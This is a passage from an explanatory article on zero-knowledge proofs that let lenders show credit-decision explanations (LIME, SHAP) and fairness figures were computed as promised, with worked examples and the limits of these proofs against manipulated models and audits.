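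*Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how such proofs work. Software rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers and encodes all the intermediate results in a polynomial. The verifier then tests the polynomial at a few points. Two different polynomials of degree *D* agree at no more than *D* points, so a false calculation will almost certainly fail at a point drawn at random from a vastly larger set. The verifier therefore does far less work than the bank.

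### How ExpProof works

The bank first publishes the model's architecture and LIME's settings, such as how far to alter each record and how strongly to penalise extra features. It also publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a secret random number. Each explanation then takes five steps.

1. The applicant sends her record and a random number of her own.
2. The bank adds the two random numbers to get a key. A scrambling function turns the key into a long series of unpredictable numbers, which determine the synthetic applicants.
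3. The bank scores the applicant and all the synthetic applicants with the committed weights, and fits LIME's line.
4. It returns the decision, the most important features and a proof.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published settings and commitments.

The shared key matters because two runs of LIME can give different reasons for the same decision. If the bank chose the random numbers alone, it could rerun LIME until an awkward feature dropped out, then prove that it had computed the last run correctly. If a feature appears in 80% of runs, the bank would need five runs on average to get one without it. In ExpProof, a bank that has committed to 58 and then receives 17 from the applicant must use their sum, 75, as the key. The applicant doesn't know the bank's number, so she can't control the result either.

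### Checking LIME's line without refitting it

LIME's lasso regression needs many rounds of adjustment, and proving every round would be expensive. ExpProof lets the bank fit the line in the ordinary way and prove only that the result is close to the best possible. The quantity to minimise is

$$P(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where *n* is the number of synthetic applicants, *X* holds their feature values, *y* their scores, *w* the line's coefficients and α the penalty. Any distance weights go into *X* and *y* beforehand. A second formula, the dual, sets a floor under *P*:

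$$D(v)=-\frac{n}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2-v^{\top}y,\qquad \lVert X^{\top}v\rVert_\infty\le\alpha$$

For every list of numbers *v* that meets the condition on the right, *D(v)* is at most the lowest value that *P* can take. The bank supplies one such *v* and proves that *P(w)* − *D(v)* is at most a published tolerance, ε, so no other line can have a value of *P* more than ε below the bank's. This check takes one round of arithmetic, no matter how long the bank spent fitting the line.

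Suppose there are only two synthetic applicants. One has an income one unit above the real applicant's and a score 0.3 higher, and the other has an income one unit lower and a score 0.3 lower. With α = 0.1, the best slope is 0.20.

| Slope the bank reports | *P* | Highest possible *D* | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| −0.20 | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.120 |

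A tolerance ε of 0.001 would expose the second and third slopes, but 0.005 would let the bank report anything from 0.10 to 0.30, so the bank shouldn't choose ε. Even a small tolerance could leave some freedom when two features, such as income and monthly deposits, carry nearly the same information, because moving weight from one to the other barely changes *P*.

### Speed and fidelity

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on census incomes, Taiwanese credit card customers and German Credit, using 300 synthetic applicants per explanation. On neural networks, a standard LIME explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to verify, and no proof exceeded about 13 kilobytes.

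They also tested BorderLIME, a version for applicants so far below the cut-off that the model rejects all their neighbours too. BorderLIME searches for a nearby point where the model makes the opposite decision and fits the line there. The table gives averages for one common setting, in which the alterations follow a bell curve and all synthetic applicants count equally.

| | Neural network, LIME | Neural network, BorderLIME | Random forest, LIME | Random forest, BorderLIME |
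|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to prove | 1.17 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 8.46 |
| Seconds to verify | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Proof size (kilobytes) | 10.4 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 17.3 |

To measure fidelity, the researchers counted how often the explanation and the model gave the same decision for 1,000 points near the applicant. The versions of standard LIME scored about the same, so the researchers favour the setting in the table, which avoids the extra computation of proving distance weights. BorderLIME was at least as faithful as standard LIME, and sometimes more so. For neural networks, using 5,000 synthetic applicants instead of 300 improved fidelity in every case, but the proof times are for 300. Fidelity scores can also be high simply because the model treats nearly all of an applicant's neighbours alike. If it refuses 97% of them, a rule that refuses everyone scores 97%.

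Proofs for 10,000 refusals, at 1.17 minutes each, would occupy one server for about eight days. That is manageable, but the server had 64 processors and the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the forests had five or six trees, where a lender's might have hundreds. The proof software also required rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point.

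Gradient boosting, the most common type of model in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, is another obstacle. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) found in *ZK-SR117* that EZKL, the software library ExpProof relies on, could not represent such models without custom work.

An explanation that uses 300 synthetic applicants needs 301 predictions, so faster methods may come from research on proving single predictions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, with moderately larger proofs. The method relies on models that behave differently also having different traces of their internal calculations. It may therefore be less suited to catching a bank that swaps in a nearly identical model that gives women slightly lower scores.

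### The missing proof for SHAP

Nobody appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof for SHAP's feature attributions. *XorSHAP* computes SHAP values for tree models while keeping each party's data hidden from the others, but its purpose is privacy. *ZK-Value* (2026) and *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) do prove that Shapley values were computed correctly, but they divide the value of a dataset among its training records, for instance to decide how much to pay the people who sold them, rather than an applicant's score among her features.

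*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) is the closest successor to ExpProof. It proves that a classifier's verdict on a satellite photograph and a map of the areas that influenced it were both computed as promised, so that a jury can settle disputes over carbon credits. Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto avoided explainers that remove features, partly because the altered inputs can be unlike anything in the real data.

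A proof for SHAP would have to cover the individual attributions as well as their total. In the earlier example with two features, the correct attributions of −0.20 for income and −0.30 for debt add up to −0.50, but so do −0.45 and −0.05. The bank would have to prove the model's score for every mixture of applicant and reference data that it used. KernelSHAP's regression should be easier to prove, because anyone can check a solution by substituting it into a set of linear equations.

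The bank would also have to commit to its reference data, and an auditor would have to draw the sample. Otherwise, the bank could pick a sample that hides the effect of sex, and the proof would still be valid.

### Correctly computed but unfaithful explanations

ExpProof guarantees that an explanation is correctly computed, meaning the agreed procedure produced it, but not that the explanation is faithful to the model.

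| What a bank might do | Would ExpProof prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Score the applicant with one model and explain another | Yes |
| Alter LIME's coefficients afterwards | Yes, beyond the tolerance |
| Rerun LIME until an awkward reason disappears | Yes |
| Commit to a model that discriminates | No |
| Use a credit record that contains a stranger's default | No |
| Commit to a model with a separate rule for synthetic applicants | No |
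| Omit a reason when it writes the refusal letter | No |

The first answer depends on every applicant seeing the same commitment. If a bank could give each applicant a different commitment, it could also use a different model for each, so it needs to publish the commitment where everyone can check it. It also needs a new commitment whenever it retrains the model.

ExpProof could indirectly help an applicant find errors in her record, because she needs the record to check the proof. But the proof is equally valid whether the record is right or wrong. Uddin and colleagues had a similar problem with real mortgage applications, where an extreme placeholder code distorted their fairness figure until they cleaned the data.

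The most serious gap is that the proof doesn't stop a model from applying a separate rule to the synthetic applicants LIME generates. A bank could commit to a model like the one Slack and colleagues used to mislead LIME, run LIME exactly as agreed and issue a valid proof with every misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent this kind of manipulation, and their experiments measured fidelity and computational overhead on ordinary models. A customer who reads that her explanation is "verified" could easily assume that the stated reasons are the real ones.

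Storing explanations in a tamper-proof record provides even less assurance. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system that writes its results to a blockchain, which prevents later changes. By the paper's own account, however, someone who controlled the server could fabricate an explanation before it was recorded.

### Proofs about training and fairness

Yadav and colleagues suggest closing the gap with a proof of training, which shows that the committed model came from an agreed learning algorithm. Policharla (2024) summarises an early version, limited to logistic regression, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) produced the first such proof for XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, in *ZKBoost*. A bank can pass only if it knows a dataset from which the algorithm produces the committed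 model, so a model assembled by hand from two separate rules should fail.

But the bank still chooses the dataset. Luck and colleagues altered only the training data and then trained their models honestly. One model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new data from the same distribution. Six of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. The researchers didn't test explanations, but a bank could presumably use training data to teach a model a separate rule for synthetic applicants.

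Luck and colleagues' manipulation depended on knowing some or all of the audit data in advance, so they recommend that auditors test the model on data that is independent of the model and its training data. In practice, the bank should commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh sample.

A bank can also prove facts about its decisions on real people, and a separate rule for synthetic applicants can't distort those facts. Uddin and colleagues proved the difference in a model's approval rates between groups, using 32,768 US mortgage applications from 2022. They split the records into 32 batches, and each took under four seconds to prove. The combined result was within 0.0029 of the true difference. They designed the system around SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve had already replaced, but the calculation doesn't depend on it. The proof doesn't explain the difference, so an auditor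 would still have to look for proxies.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how an auditor can run fewer model evaluations by having the bank do most of them and spot-checking its answers. Let *g* be the margin between a result that should pass and one that should fail. An auditor working alone needs on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations, but with this method needs only about 1/*g*. For a margin of two percentage points, that is roughly 50 instead of 2,500, ignoring constant factors. The auditor still has to collect about 2,500 fresh cases, because the bank's help doesn't reduce the number of real people needed to estimate a rate.

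### When a simpler check is enough

A bank examiner who is allowed to inspect the model has little need for a zero-knowledge proof, because the examiner can confirm that the weights match the commitment and rerun LIME with the same key. These proofs are more useful to people who can't see the model, such as applicants, consumer groups and banks that buy scores with the reasons already attached.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying the program. *Who Audits the Auditor?* puts the typical slowdown for tree models at 10% to 30%. Uddin and colleagues note that the examiner has to trust the manufacturer, and that researchers have broken the protection on some Intel chips. Like ExpProof, the hardware would run LIME correctly even on a model built to mislead LIME.

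Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs best suit on-demand audits, where somebody asks for evidence about particular results. For routine supervision, a regulator could require proofs for a random 5% of explanations, chosen after the bank has issued them all. If the bank had falsified 50, the chance of selecting at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92%. A refused applicant whose explanation was not selected would still need the right to request a proof for it.
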